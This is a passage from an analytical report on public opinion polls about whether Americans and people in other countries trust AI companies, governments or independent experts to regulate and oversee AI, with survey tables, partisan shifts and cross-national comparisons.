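Companies also did better than government in Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025). Fathom, a US group that promotes oversight of AI by independent experts, surveyed 2,036 people in August and September 2025. It asked how much they trusted various institutions "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". Half trusted the technology companies developing AI either a lot or some, and 42% trusted federal agencies, with 8% answering "don't know" in each case. The 35% that Fathom's summary gives for the federal government is the share who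 trusted elected officials in Washington. People apparently trust agencies more than politicians, but Pew's wording doesn't separate the two.

Fathom's figures are much higher than Pew's, partly because the answer scales differ. "Some" was the second-highest of Fathom's four levels of trust but the middle one of Pew's five levels of confidence. If "some" counts as trust in both polls, the companies lead the government (or its agencies) by eight points in each. The size of that lead is more reliable than the level of trust in either institution.

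The government did even worse in a May 2026 Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults. In *The AI Trust Report*, Laughlin (2026) subtracted the share who said an institution could not be trusted to use AI responsibly from the share who said it could. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28, the lowest of 16 entries and one point below Hollywood. But the question was about using AI, so respondents might have been thinking of government surveillance or of a welfare office that leaves decisions to software. Neither has much to do with how well the government would regulate an AI developer.

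In two large surveys, people rated each institution separately and still trusted AI companies least. For Anthropic (2026), YouGov surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. It found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, while 20% trusted the federal government. Anthropic is itself an AI company, but it published the results alongside its proposals for mandatory safety testing, so the low score was less awkward for it than it seems.

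The University of Southern California (USC) conducted the other survey, on data centers, among 2,980 adults in October 2026. According to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's best interest, and 59% said the same of the national government. "Big tech" is a broader and older category than AI companies, and because the survey was about data centers, some respondents may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

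Companies tend to get better ratings when the question is about developing AI or keeping it within guardrails, and worse ratings when it is about making decisions for everyone or serving society's interest, so they don't always rate higher than government. The subject of the question seems to matter at least as much as whether people have to choose between the two.

### Choosing who decides

Verasight conducted its poll of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. It paid for the poll itself. On safety disputes in general, 49% chose the answer "The government should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree". Another 15% would leave the final say to the companies, and 35% weren't sure. (In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), the companies' share is 16%,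 presumably because of rounding.)

When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether the disputed model was safe, 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans said the government should have the final say. The Democratic result is more surprising, since Donald Trump was president and Pew had found four months earlier that 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. In the dispute between the government and Anthropic, Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%. Democrats also trusted the government more than Anthropic, though they were less inclined to do so than Republicans.

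Adults under 30 were the most willing to give the final say to the government (58%) and also to the companies (19%). Both shares were the highest because only 22% of adults under 30 were unsure, compared with 42% of people aged 50 to 64.

### How both patterns can hold

People can rate AI companies slightly above the government and still want the government to have the final say. A company that judges its own model has a financial interest in the result, and voters can't remove its managers.

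Pew also asked about different tasks, developing AI responsibly for companies and regulating it effectively for government. The companies' eight-point lead may only mean that people think the government's task is harder, which is not a reason to let companies do the regulating.

The forced-choice results also leave out many more people. More than 90% of respondents gave a rating on Pew's questions, but fewer than half picked a side on Verasight's question about the disputed model. The undecided could overturn that result by splitting 37 to 19 in Anthropic's favour, which is unlikely but possible. To overturn the result on who should have the final say, nearly all of the undecided would have to side with the companies. The finding that Americans want the government to have the final say is therefore much more robust than the finding that they trust it more to assess a model.

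Anthropic is also a poor stand-in for AI companies in general because many people have no view of it. In Morning Consult's tracking surveys for March and April 2026, 73% of adults had no opinion or didn't know whether they trusted Anthropic to do the right thing, while 17% trusted it and 9% did not. Some of Verasight's respondents may have preferred the government simply because they had heard of it. The result might have been closer if the question had compared the government with Google, whose Gemini chatbot is better known and more trusted.

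People can support a government power without trusting the government to use it well. In Verasight's poll, 81% said that the federal government should be able to stop a company from releasing an AI system that "is found to pose a risk". Because the question described the risk as already found, somebody who doubts that officials could recognise a dangerous system could still agree. The result is good evidence that people accept government intervention in principle, but it doesn't show that they would back an agency that blocked a popular product on disputed evidence.

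### Doubts about companies' motives

Several AI companies have proposed rules for their own industry. In Verasight's June poll, 43% of Americans said these proposals were primarily designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% said they were primarily designed to protect the public. Another 15% said the proposals were designed to do both equally, and 33% weren't sure or didn't have enough information. Among adults under 30, 53% said the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies.

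The wording may have influenced these answers a little. The option about self-interest also mentioned favouring established companies and blocking competition, which is a more specific accusation than selfishness. No answer quite fitted people who thought the companies were only trying to improve their image. But 9% is so low that better wording would be unlikely to raise it much.

This suspicion is about integrity and benevolence more than ability, and Morning Consult's results show the same pattern. Given a list of favourable statements about US AI companies, 24% of adults agreed that they were innovative and had developed impressive technology. Only 13% agreed that they were sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products, and 12% that their leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. Building a more capable model would therefore not address the main reasons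 for public distrust.

Trust is especially low when polls ask about the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in these leaders, while 74% had not so much or none. The 74% includes the 45% of all respondents who chose "none at all", about twice the share who had no confidence in US companies on Pew's scale. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a daily question from November, also asked about leaders. Respondents may be reacting to one or two famous executives, so these results shouldn't be used to measure trust in the firms or their safety teams.

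Individual AI companies poll better than the industry as a whole. For the average AI brand that Morning Consult tracks, 25% of adults trusted the brand to do the right thing, 17% didn't, and 58% had no opinion. That is a net score of +8, whereas AI companies as a group scored −14 for using AI responsibly. The difference may arise because people associate "AI companies" with job losses and fake videos, but associate a brand like Gemini with everyday help, such as with a recipe.

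Americans don't consider AI companies exceptionally harmful either. Verasight asked whether various types of company did more good than harm. For AI companies, 27% said more good, 37% more harm, and 37% about equal amounts. Social media and tobacco companies did considerably worse, with 51% and 75% saying more harm. Pharmaceutical companies did slightly better than AI companies, with 31%.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the theory that people demand regulation because they think business is dishonest. Since 81% would let the government block a risky system and only 37% think AI companies do more harm than good, at least 44% of adults want the government to have this power but don't think the companies do more harm than good. The model by Aghion and colleagues can account for this group if it is modified so that officials can tell harmful businesses from harmless ones. Verasight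 asked about a government that blocks only the systems it has found to be risky. A person can want that even if they think most companies are decent, just as people who are grateful for medicines want the government to keep unsafe ones off the market.

### Changes since 2018

Before most people had used a chatbot, Americans already had more confidence in technology companies than in the federal government to manage AI. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and asked them to rate each separately. About four in ten had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies, compared with about a quarter for the federal government.

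Trust in the companies looked far lower in July 2023, when YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, while 56% supported a federal agency to do it and 14% did not. The poll asked about executives acting as regulators, a role that even people who admire them might not want them to have, so it does not show that trust had collapsed since 2018. It also shows how much a sponsor can influence the results through its choice of question, even when none of the answers are false.

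Only repeated questions show trends reliably, and they show modest changes. Pew found that 59% of Americans distrusted companies in both August 2024 and February 2026. Distrust of the government rose from 62% to 67%. All of that increase was in the share with no confidence at all, which went from 21% to 26%. Fathom found that trust in federal regulators and technology companies was essentially unchanged between September 2024 and its 2025 survey.

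Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, after rising for two years. It was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. The fall was steepest among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup and Bentley University asked respondents, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" The question covers a bank that screens loan applications with AI as well as the company that built the model, so the decline may partly reflect young people's experience of applying for jobs with employers that use AI.

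Morning Consult's more frequent surveys suggest a similar turning point. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands rose from about 6 in January 2025 to 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Meanwhile, the share of adults who said they used AI chatbots grew from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, so familiarity evidently doesn't guarantee trust. Laughlin points out that the decline coincided with news of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, and of mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, but the timing alone can't show which of these, if any, contributed to it.

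### The partisan reversal

Pew's totals were stable between the two surveys, but views within the parties changed a lot. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, with little or no confidence. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president during the first survey, and Donald Trump, a Republican, during the second.

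| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Democrats' distrust of the government rose by 20 points, and Republicans' fell by 9. Democrats' distrust of the companies rose by 6 points and Republicans' fell by 7, so overall distrust of them didn't change. Some people will have changed party between the two dates, but party switching at normal rates couldn't account for a 20-point change in 18 months.

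In 2024, the companies' lead over the government came entirely from Republicans. Democrats, with a Democratic president in office, trusted the government slightly more than the companies. By 2026, both Republicans and Democrats trusted the companies more, so Democrats' ranking had reversed in 18 months on the same pair of questions.

A rough calculation separates the effect of the presidency from a general loss of confidence. Suppose that losing the presidency raises a party's distrust by p points, that winning it lowers distrust by the same amount, and that distrust in both parties also changes by t points for other reasons. For the government,

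Democrats: t + p = 20

Republicans: t − p = −9

which gives p = 14.5 and t = 5.5. On these assumptions, the change of president moved each party by about 15 points, while confidence fell by 5 or 6 points across the board. The same calculation for companies gives a p of 6.5 and practically no general trend. The assumption of equal and opposite effects may well be wrong, since losing an election could hurt more than winning one helps. In that case, some of what looks like a general loss of confidence is also partisan.

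Much of what people mean by "the U.S. government" in Pew's question, then, is the current administration. But their answers reflect more than their opinion of the president. Even when their own party held the White House, 54% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. A new president can change confidence in the government a fair amount without raising it to a majority.

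People might also have changed their minds because of what the new administration did about AI, which would be a good reason. The speed of the change counts somewhat against this explanation. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites a separate Pew survey from March 2025, about two months after Trump took office, in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. The wording differed from that of the 2024 and 2026 surveys, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, Republicans were already the more trusting party before the administration had much of a record on AI.

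It is less obvious why the presidency should affect trust in companies. Democrats may have come to see the industry as an ally of the administration, or people may expect companies to behave better under a president they think will monitor them. Morning Consult's figures suggest that Democrats lost trust more slowly than they would have if the election itself had turned them against the companies. Their net trust in AI brands was still above 12 in October 2025, nine months into Trump's term, and then fell to 7.4 by April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18.

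In Gallup's survey, Republicans were still the party with the most trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, but their trust fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest decline of any political group. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pew's findings, because Republicans' trust could have risen sharply after the 2024 election and then lost part of the gain, and Gallup asked about all businesses.

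In the game models, discerning users give a safety agency an incentive to enforce its rules. The agency would have little of that incentive if public trust in it also rose and fell with elections.

### Which government people have in mind

Answers become more partisan the more directly a question refers to the president. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done better on AI regulation. That 65-point gap is five times the 13-point gap on Pew's question about the government. It was still the smallest gap of the eight, so AI is not yet as partisan as immigration or inflation. On AI regulation, 24% of all respondents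 said Harris would have done about the same, more than on any other issue.

Many Americans don't trust either party to handle AI well. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Yet only 23% trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI than the Republican Party, and 21% trusted the Republicans more. The largest group, 39%, trusted neither to do a good job. A change of government might therefore disappoint people who now blame Trump.

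Americans seem to give contradictory answers about whether Washington or the states should regulate AI. In Annenberg's poll, 52% said the federal government should take the lead, 15% said state governments should, and 33% were unsure. But *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, a collection of polls from Public Citizen, which campaigns for tighter regulation, cites a survey with a different result. In that May 2025 survey for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, voters trusted the states over the federal government by more than three to one. The survey also asked about a proposed ban on state AI laws, and one of its questions compared "state and local leaders" with "politicians in Congress", a less favorable description of the federal side. When Fathom's respondents rated state and federal agencies separately, trust was almost equal, at 44% and 42%.

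People may trust one institution more and still think the other should act, as with companies and government. Annenberg's results by party support this. In early 2026, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI, although Pew found in the same weeks that Democrats had less confidence in it than Republicans did. Democrats seem to believe that AI is the federal government's job despite their low opinion of the people running it.

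Most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to do more to regulate AI. In Annenberg's first survey, 65% of adults said it had done too little, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, while 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said "too little". The overall figure was 68% in June and July, a change within the margin of error. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a clearer rise of six points in support for more regulation between December 2025 and October 2026. In the USC survey that October, 76% said the government was doing too little, including 73% of people who used AI every day.

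Pew's and Annenberg's results from early 2026 together suggest that at least about a third of US adults distrusted the government on AI and still wanted it to do more. If 67% of adults lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI and 65% thought it had done too little, at least 67 + 65 − 100 = 32% must have held both opinions. This minimum is approximate because the surveys questioned different people and Annenberg's covered only citizens. The real share is probably a good deal larger.

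Many of these people may lack confidence in the government to regulate AI because they think it has done too little. Public Citizen cites a Pew report from April 2025 in which about six in ten adults were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, described the president's policy to the Associated Press as "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". Someone with that view would not be contradicting themselves by telling Pew that they had no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and telling Annenberg that it had done too little. Passing a law would answer Stewart's objection, but it would not satisfy people who expect the government to write bad rules.

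## Support for independent and shared oversight

People who expect the government to write bad rules might still welcome oversight by somebody else. When pollsters offer choices beyond companies and government, respondents tend to prefer independent experts and partnerships. It is less clear what people want these bodies to do, or whether they would trust a real one as much as the one they imagine.

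### Partnerships in the RAND survey

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 US adults for RAND, a research institute, in March and April 2025 (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). They asked how important it was for a "responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit organisation, to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 10, 78% answered 6 or more, including 48% who answered 10.

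Almost anyone could agree with this, because the question mentioned no drawbacks and described the overseer as responsible. The next, harder question asked people whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They had to pick one of seven answers: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above".

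"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among people who chose anything else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while the US government and private firms had moderate support. The partnerships' lead is smaller than it sounds because it leaves out everyone who chose "none of the above". If 30% of respondents chose that answer, for example, the partnerships would have needed only a little over 35% of the whole sample between them to win more than half of the rest. "None of the above" must have had at least about 20%, or the more popular partnership would have beaten it.

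The names of the partnerships are also vague. The paper's examples of multinational oversight include an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites, and a joint research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but respondents may have pictured a group of companies from several countries.

### How views on monitoring relate to the choice

Sargent and colleagues also examined which respondents chose which answer. They used a multinomial logit regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of choosing a given answer instead of a baseline answer, in this case "none of the above". For each answer k,

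ln(P_k / P_none) = a_k + b_k M + other factors

where P_k is the probability that someone chooses k, P_none is the probability that they choose "none of the above", and M is how important they think monitoring is. Each extra point on M multiplies the odds of choosing k over "none of the above" by e to the power b_k. The other factors are people's views on US and Chinese leadership in AI, their sex, their generation and their household income.

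| Answer | b_k | Odds multiplied by, for one extra point | For five extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 0.208 | 1.23 | 2.8 |
| US government | 0.111 | 1.12 | 1.7 |
| Public-private partnership | 0.023 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| Private firms | −0.097 | 0.91 | 0.6 |
| No oversight necessary | −0.314 | 0.73 | 0.2 |
| Foreign government | −0.369 | 0.69 | 0.2 |

People who think monitoring is more important are more likely to choose a multinational partnership and, to a lesser extent, the US government, and less likely to choose private firms. These associations are statistically significant, but the association for public-private partnerships is not. So although both kinds of partnership were popular, only the multinational one appealed especially to people who care about monitoring. This may be because a public-private partnership would give AI companies a share of the control.

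National rivalry also affects the choice. In the same survey, 72% rated US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who were more worried about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but not clearly more or less likely to choose a multinational partnership. The paper concludes that Americans see AI as a national competition but are still open to international oversight.

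Other polls suggest that this openness depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute, the think tank behind the 2023 poll on technology executives, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 55% favoured working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% were against it. The margin was narrower when Fathom asked people to choose between international coordination and the US keeping full control of its path to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose US control.

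### Managing AI is different from regulating it

The RAND survey's answers about managing and operating AI systems are weak evidence about who should regulate AI companies, even though the earlier question about monitoring may have led some respondents to think about oversight. A respondent who chose private firms might have wanted them to run AI systems under strict government supervision, just as someone can trust an airline to fly and still want a public agency to inspect its planes. Sargent and colleagues reasonably chose the words "manage and operate" because they thought the public would find control of AI easier to judge than abstract forms of governance.

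The meaning of "none of the above" is also uncertain. Sargent and colleagues treat it as a way of giving no opinion. Some of their results fit this, since people who rated US leadership in AI as less important were more likely to choose "none of the above". RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), on the same survey, reports that people less familiar with AI also rated US leadership as less important. People who chose "none of the above" may therefore have tended to know less about AI. Many Americans were also undecided when Verasight asked who should have the final say on AI safety.

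Taken literally, however, "none of the above" means that a person trusts none of the institutions listed. Many Americans lack confidence in both companies and government, so some respondents surely meant that. Others may have wanted a kind of overseer that was missing from the list, which included no independent or non-profit body even though the question about monitoring had just mentioned one. Adding "don't know" and an independent regulator to the options would have helped to separate these groups.

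### Independent experts in other polls

In October 2026, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, let respondents pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI from a list that included independent experts.

| Entity | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
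| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Independent experts came first by 15 points, but more than half of respondents left them out of their top three. This group consists of the 17% who trusted nobody on the list and another 35% who trusted at least one other entity. The low score for an international organisation contrasts with the popularity of multinational partnerships in the RAND survey. The mention of the United Nations, or the thought of an international body regulating American companies, may have put some people off.

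In the same poll, 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more. Respondents agreed less on who should regulate. Only 48% named independent experts among their three most trusted regulators, so at least 18% of respondents wanted more regulation but did not name experts.

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. The question is better than most because it mentions a tradeoff. Verasight found similar support, at 89%, for independent review of powerful models before release. But "independent" in Quinnipiac's question describes the standards and leaves open who would write them or check that companies met them. Either a government office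 or a private auditor could do both.

People may also care more about a drawback other than the one Quinnipiac mentioned. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of the poll's 1,202 respondents put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. According to the article, the poll leaves unclear how people would rank safety against competition with China.

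In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, 72% of respondents favoured having independent experts run AI safety tests, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company testing its own systems. When asked who should write the rules for AI, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together.

This division of labour would reconcile several results that seem to conflict. People can want independent experts to find out whether a model is dangerous and the government to decide what happens next. This fits Verasight's finding that far more people would give the final say to the government than to the companies. Public opinion therefore provides a stronger case for independent testing than for letting experts decide.

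### How independence could answer distrust

An oversight body with skilled staff and no commercial or electoral interests could in principle avoid the doubts about companies' motives and the government's competence. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, which draws on a database of surveys from around the world, reports that the public trusts neither technology companies nor governments to regulate AI well on their own. This supports the idea that there is room for such a body.

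An independent body might also keep people's trust when the presidency changes hands. If the same experts stayed and applied the same tests under the new president, voters would have less reason to change their opinion of the body than of the government as a whole. Companies would also benefit, because they could plan for rules that did not depend on the next election.

One question in the AI Policy Institute's poll provides slight evidence that people value this kind of stability. It concerned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI exists only by executive action, so a president could abolish it. After reading arguments for and against, 64% of respondents supported establishing it in law, 17% opposed this, and 20% weren't sure. Support was almost the same among Democrats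 (67%) and Republicans (66%).

When the poll asked only whether government experts should test AI models before release, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats were in favour. Support among Democrats was 11 points higher when the question was about making a testing office permanent "across administrations", perhaps because they wanted to protect the office from a president they distrusted. However, the questions also differed in other ways, and the sample included only about 350 Democrats, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

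The CAISI question measures support for a law, not trust in CAISI. Most respondents had probably never heard of the office before reading the description. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, so the law would make it more permanent without making it independent of the president.

### An attractive label

Companies and the federal government have records that respondents may dislike. "Independent experts" are an unspecified group with no budget, leaders or past mistakes, so each respondent can imagine experts who share their own views. Unnamed election candidates often poll better than named ones for the same reason.

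The experts' advantage looks much smaller when people are asked about each group separately, though it is hard to tell how much the experts benefit from being compared with rivals. In Fathom's 2025 survey, 56% trusted independent experts to ensure proper guardrails, only six points more than trusted technology companies. In Gallup's question on testing, the experts led each company by 35 points.

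Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey asked how much confidence people had in more specific institutions to develop and manage AI in the public's interest. According to the summary published by GovAI, then a research centre at Oxford, 50% had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and 49% in the US military. Scientific organisations came next, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies helped to found, came lower still. About twice as many people had confidence in the military as in the federal government as a whole. Independence from government is evidently not the only thing that earns trust, and these results suggest that a respected agency might do as well as an outside body.

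These ratings are old, and trust in the military to manage AI doesn't imply that people want the military to inspect chatbots. Still, the ratings are a reason to test how much support depends on the label "independent experts". A pollster could describe a proposed AI body to some respondents using only that label, and tell others who would appoint and pay its members and where they had worked before. If support were much lower in the second group, polls like Navigator's would be a poor guide to how people would react to a real body.

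### Who appoints and pays the experts

In the United States, it has become harder to create a public agency independent of the president. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that in June the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold Trump's firing of Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, overturning a 1935 precedent. Since 1914, the law had allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump had told Slaughter only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Congress could still set up a commission of AI experts, but a president could probably dismiss its members for disagreeing with him.

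If so, people's trust in the commission could come to depend on whether their party holds the presidency, as their trust in the government does. Congress could limit the damage by requiring the commission to publish its test results, which would at least make it obvious when new members ignored the evidence.

The president could not dismiss a private oversight body, but it might depend on the companies. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that each company would partner with an "independent external auditor" to assess its internal controls, and that a committee of the company's own board would evaluate the auditor's reports. If a company also chooses its auditor and pays the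 fees, the auditor risks losing a client by being strict. Auditors who work inside AI companies have a similar problem, since they rely on the companies for access.

Many of the people who told Quinnipiac they wanted independent standards probably did not have this arrangement in mind. The poll's interviews ended two days before the accord was signed, so the 86% figure does not show approval of it.

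Outside auditors also have no power to inspect a company or stop a release unless a law or contract gives it to them. If an oversight body gets its power from law, the government will usually want a say in appointments, while a body that stays independent of the government has to rely more on the companies' cooperation. Funding the body through a compulsory levy on AI companies, and having someone other than the companies choose the auditors, would reduce its dependence on them. These changes would require legislation, and therefore the support of politicians whom much of the public distrusts.

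### Trust after the first decisions

An AI oversight body would begin to draw opposition once it blocked a popular product or approved one that later caused harm. People who now agree that experts should test AI might disagree about whether the experts judged a particular case correctly. Something similar happened to health agencies during the covid pandemic, when decisions about vaccines and restrictions turned little-known officials into partisan figures.

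AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of US adults trusted information from government agencies, and that trust in federal information had fallen on a range of major issues since 2024. The presidency changed hands during that time, so some of the decline is probably partisan and may have nothing to do with the agencies' decisions. An AI oversight body that a president can control could lose public trust in the same way.

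Trust in scientists outside government also differs by party. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although Americans were not polarised over AI itself. An AI oversight body staffed by scientists could therefore inherit some of this partisan division before it made any decisions.

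## Differences between countries

Americans look unusually distrustful of their government on AI, though how unusual depends on the survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, highlights a survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest figure among the 30 countries surveyed, where the average was 54% and the highest was 81%, in Singapore. People in the countries with the least trust mostly want no less regulation than people elsewhere, which suggests that distrust of government does not reduce demand for regulation.

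### Governments and companies in 30 countries

The figures come from a survey of 23,216 people that Ipsos, a market research company, ran in March and April 2025 (Ipsos, 2025). Respondents said whether they trusted their government "to regulate AI responsibly" and whether they trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data.

| Country | Trust the government to regulate AI responsibly | Trust companies that use AI to protect personal data |
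|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 64% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 72% |
| India | 65% | 66% |
| Germany | 49% | 41% |
| Sweden | 46% | 29% |
| Great Britain | 39% | 33% |
| Hungary | 33% | 55% |
| Japan | 32% | 31% |
| United States | 31% | 33% |
| 30-country average | 54% | 48% |

Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in the United States, for a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and only 500 in many smaller countries, for a margin of about 5 points. The United States, Japan and Hungary are therefore effectively tied for last place.

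Governments scored higher than companies in 23 of the 30 countries. Companies scored higher in five, including the United States, where the two-point gap could easily be chance. The companies' lead was large only in Hungary. Ipsos summarised the overall result as "More trust governments than companies developing AI", but the question was not limited to companies developing AI. A respondent who worries about what a supermarket does with her shopping history would count as distrusting companies, whatever she thinks of the firms that build AI models.

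Across all 30 countries, those that trust their governments more also tend to trust companies more, with a correlation of about 0.8. Few populations, then, trust the government because they distrust companies, or the reverse. People in Southeast Asia mostly trust both, while people in North America and much of western Europe trust neither very much.

The company figures barely changed in the next edition of the survey. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 47% of people across 32 countries trusted companies with their data in 2026, compared with 37% in Britain. Britain's four-point rise is within the margin of error.

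### Trust in foreign regulators

Pew asked a similar question in 25 countries in spring 2025, but about countries and the European Union (EU) instead of governments. It asked how much people trusted each "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The figures below combine "a lot of trust" and "some trust", and come from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025).

| Respondents in | Their own country | The EU | The United States | China |
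|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| Hungary | 56% | 56% | 56% | 43% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Argentina | 33% | 31% | 35% | 39% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

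The United States is less of an outlier here, because people in Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan all trusted their own countries less than Americans trusted theirs. Americans trusted the EU about as much as their own country, although the EU has no authority over what American companies do in the United States.

Greeks trusted their own country less than they trusted the EU, the United States or even China. In theory, people who have given up on their own politicians could still welcome an overseer from abroad, and Greeks already have one in the EU. In five of the nine member states Pew surveyed, people's trust in the EU and in their own country differed by no more than a point. The EU led by 16 points in Greece, and it also led in Spain and Italy, while Poles trusted their own country more, by nine points.

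Trust in the EU and the United States to regulate AI varies with political views. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that 43% of supporters of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist party, trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 78% of other Germans. In Poland, the figure was 61% among people with a favourable view of the EU and 17% among those with an unfavourable one. Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe tended to trust the United States more than their compatriots did. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States on AI, compared with 15% of those on the left. Presumably few respondents had compared European and American AI law. Their answers probably reflected their political loyalties and, for the United States, their views of Donald Trump, who was president when the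 survey took place in spring 2025.

*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party trusted their own country to regulate AI more than other people did. So the partisan pattern in American polls is fairly ordinary. A European AI regulator would avoid the swings that come with national elections, but it would start with little trust among voters who dislike the EU.

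In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it, and in Greece the difference was 35 points. The associationist view predicts this, but it also fits the simpler idea that people who trust the regulator have less reason to be concerned.

### Confidence in those who develop AI

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is the broadest comparison. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG helped pay for the study and has a commercial interest in how businesses govern AI, but the university team carried out the research independently.

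The survey asked how much confidence people had in various bodies "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". Universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations came first. In advanced economies, 78% of people had at least moderate confidence in them, compared with 64% for big technology companies and 58% for national governments. In emerging economies, the figures were 88%, 84% and 65%.

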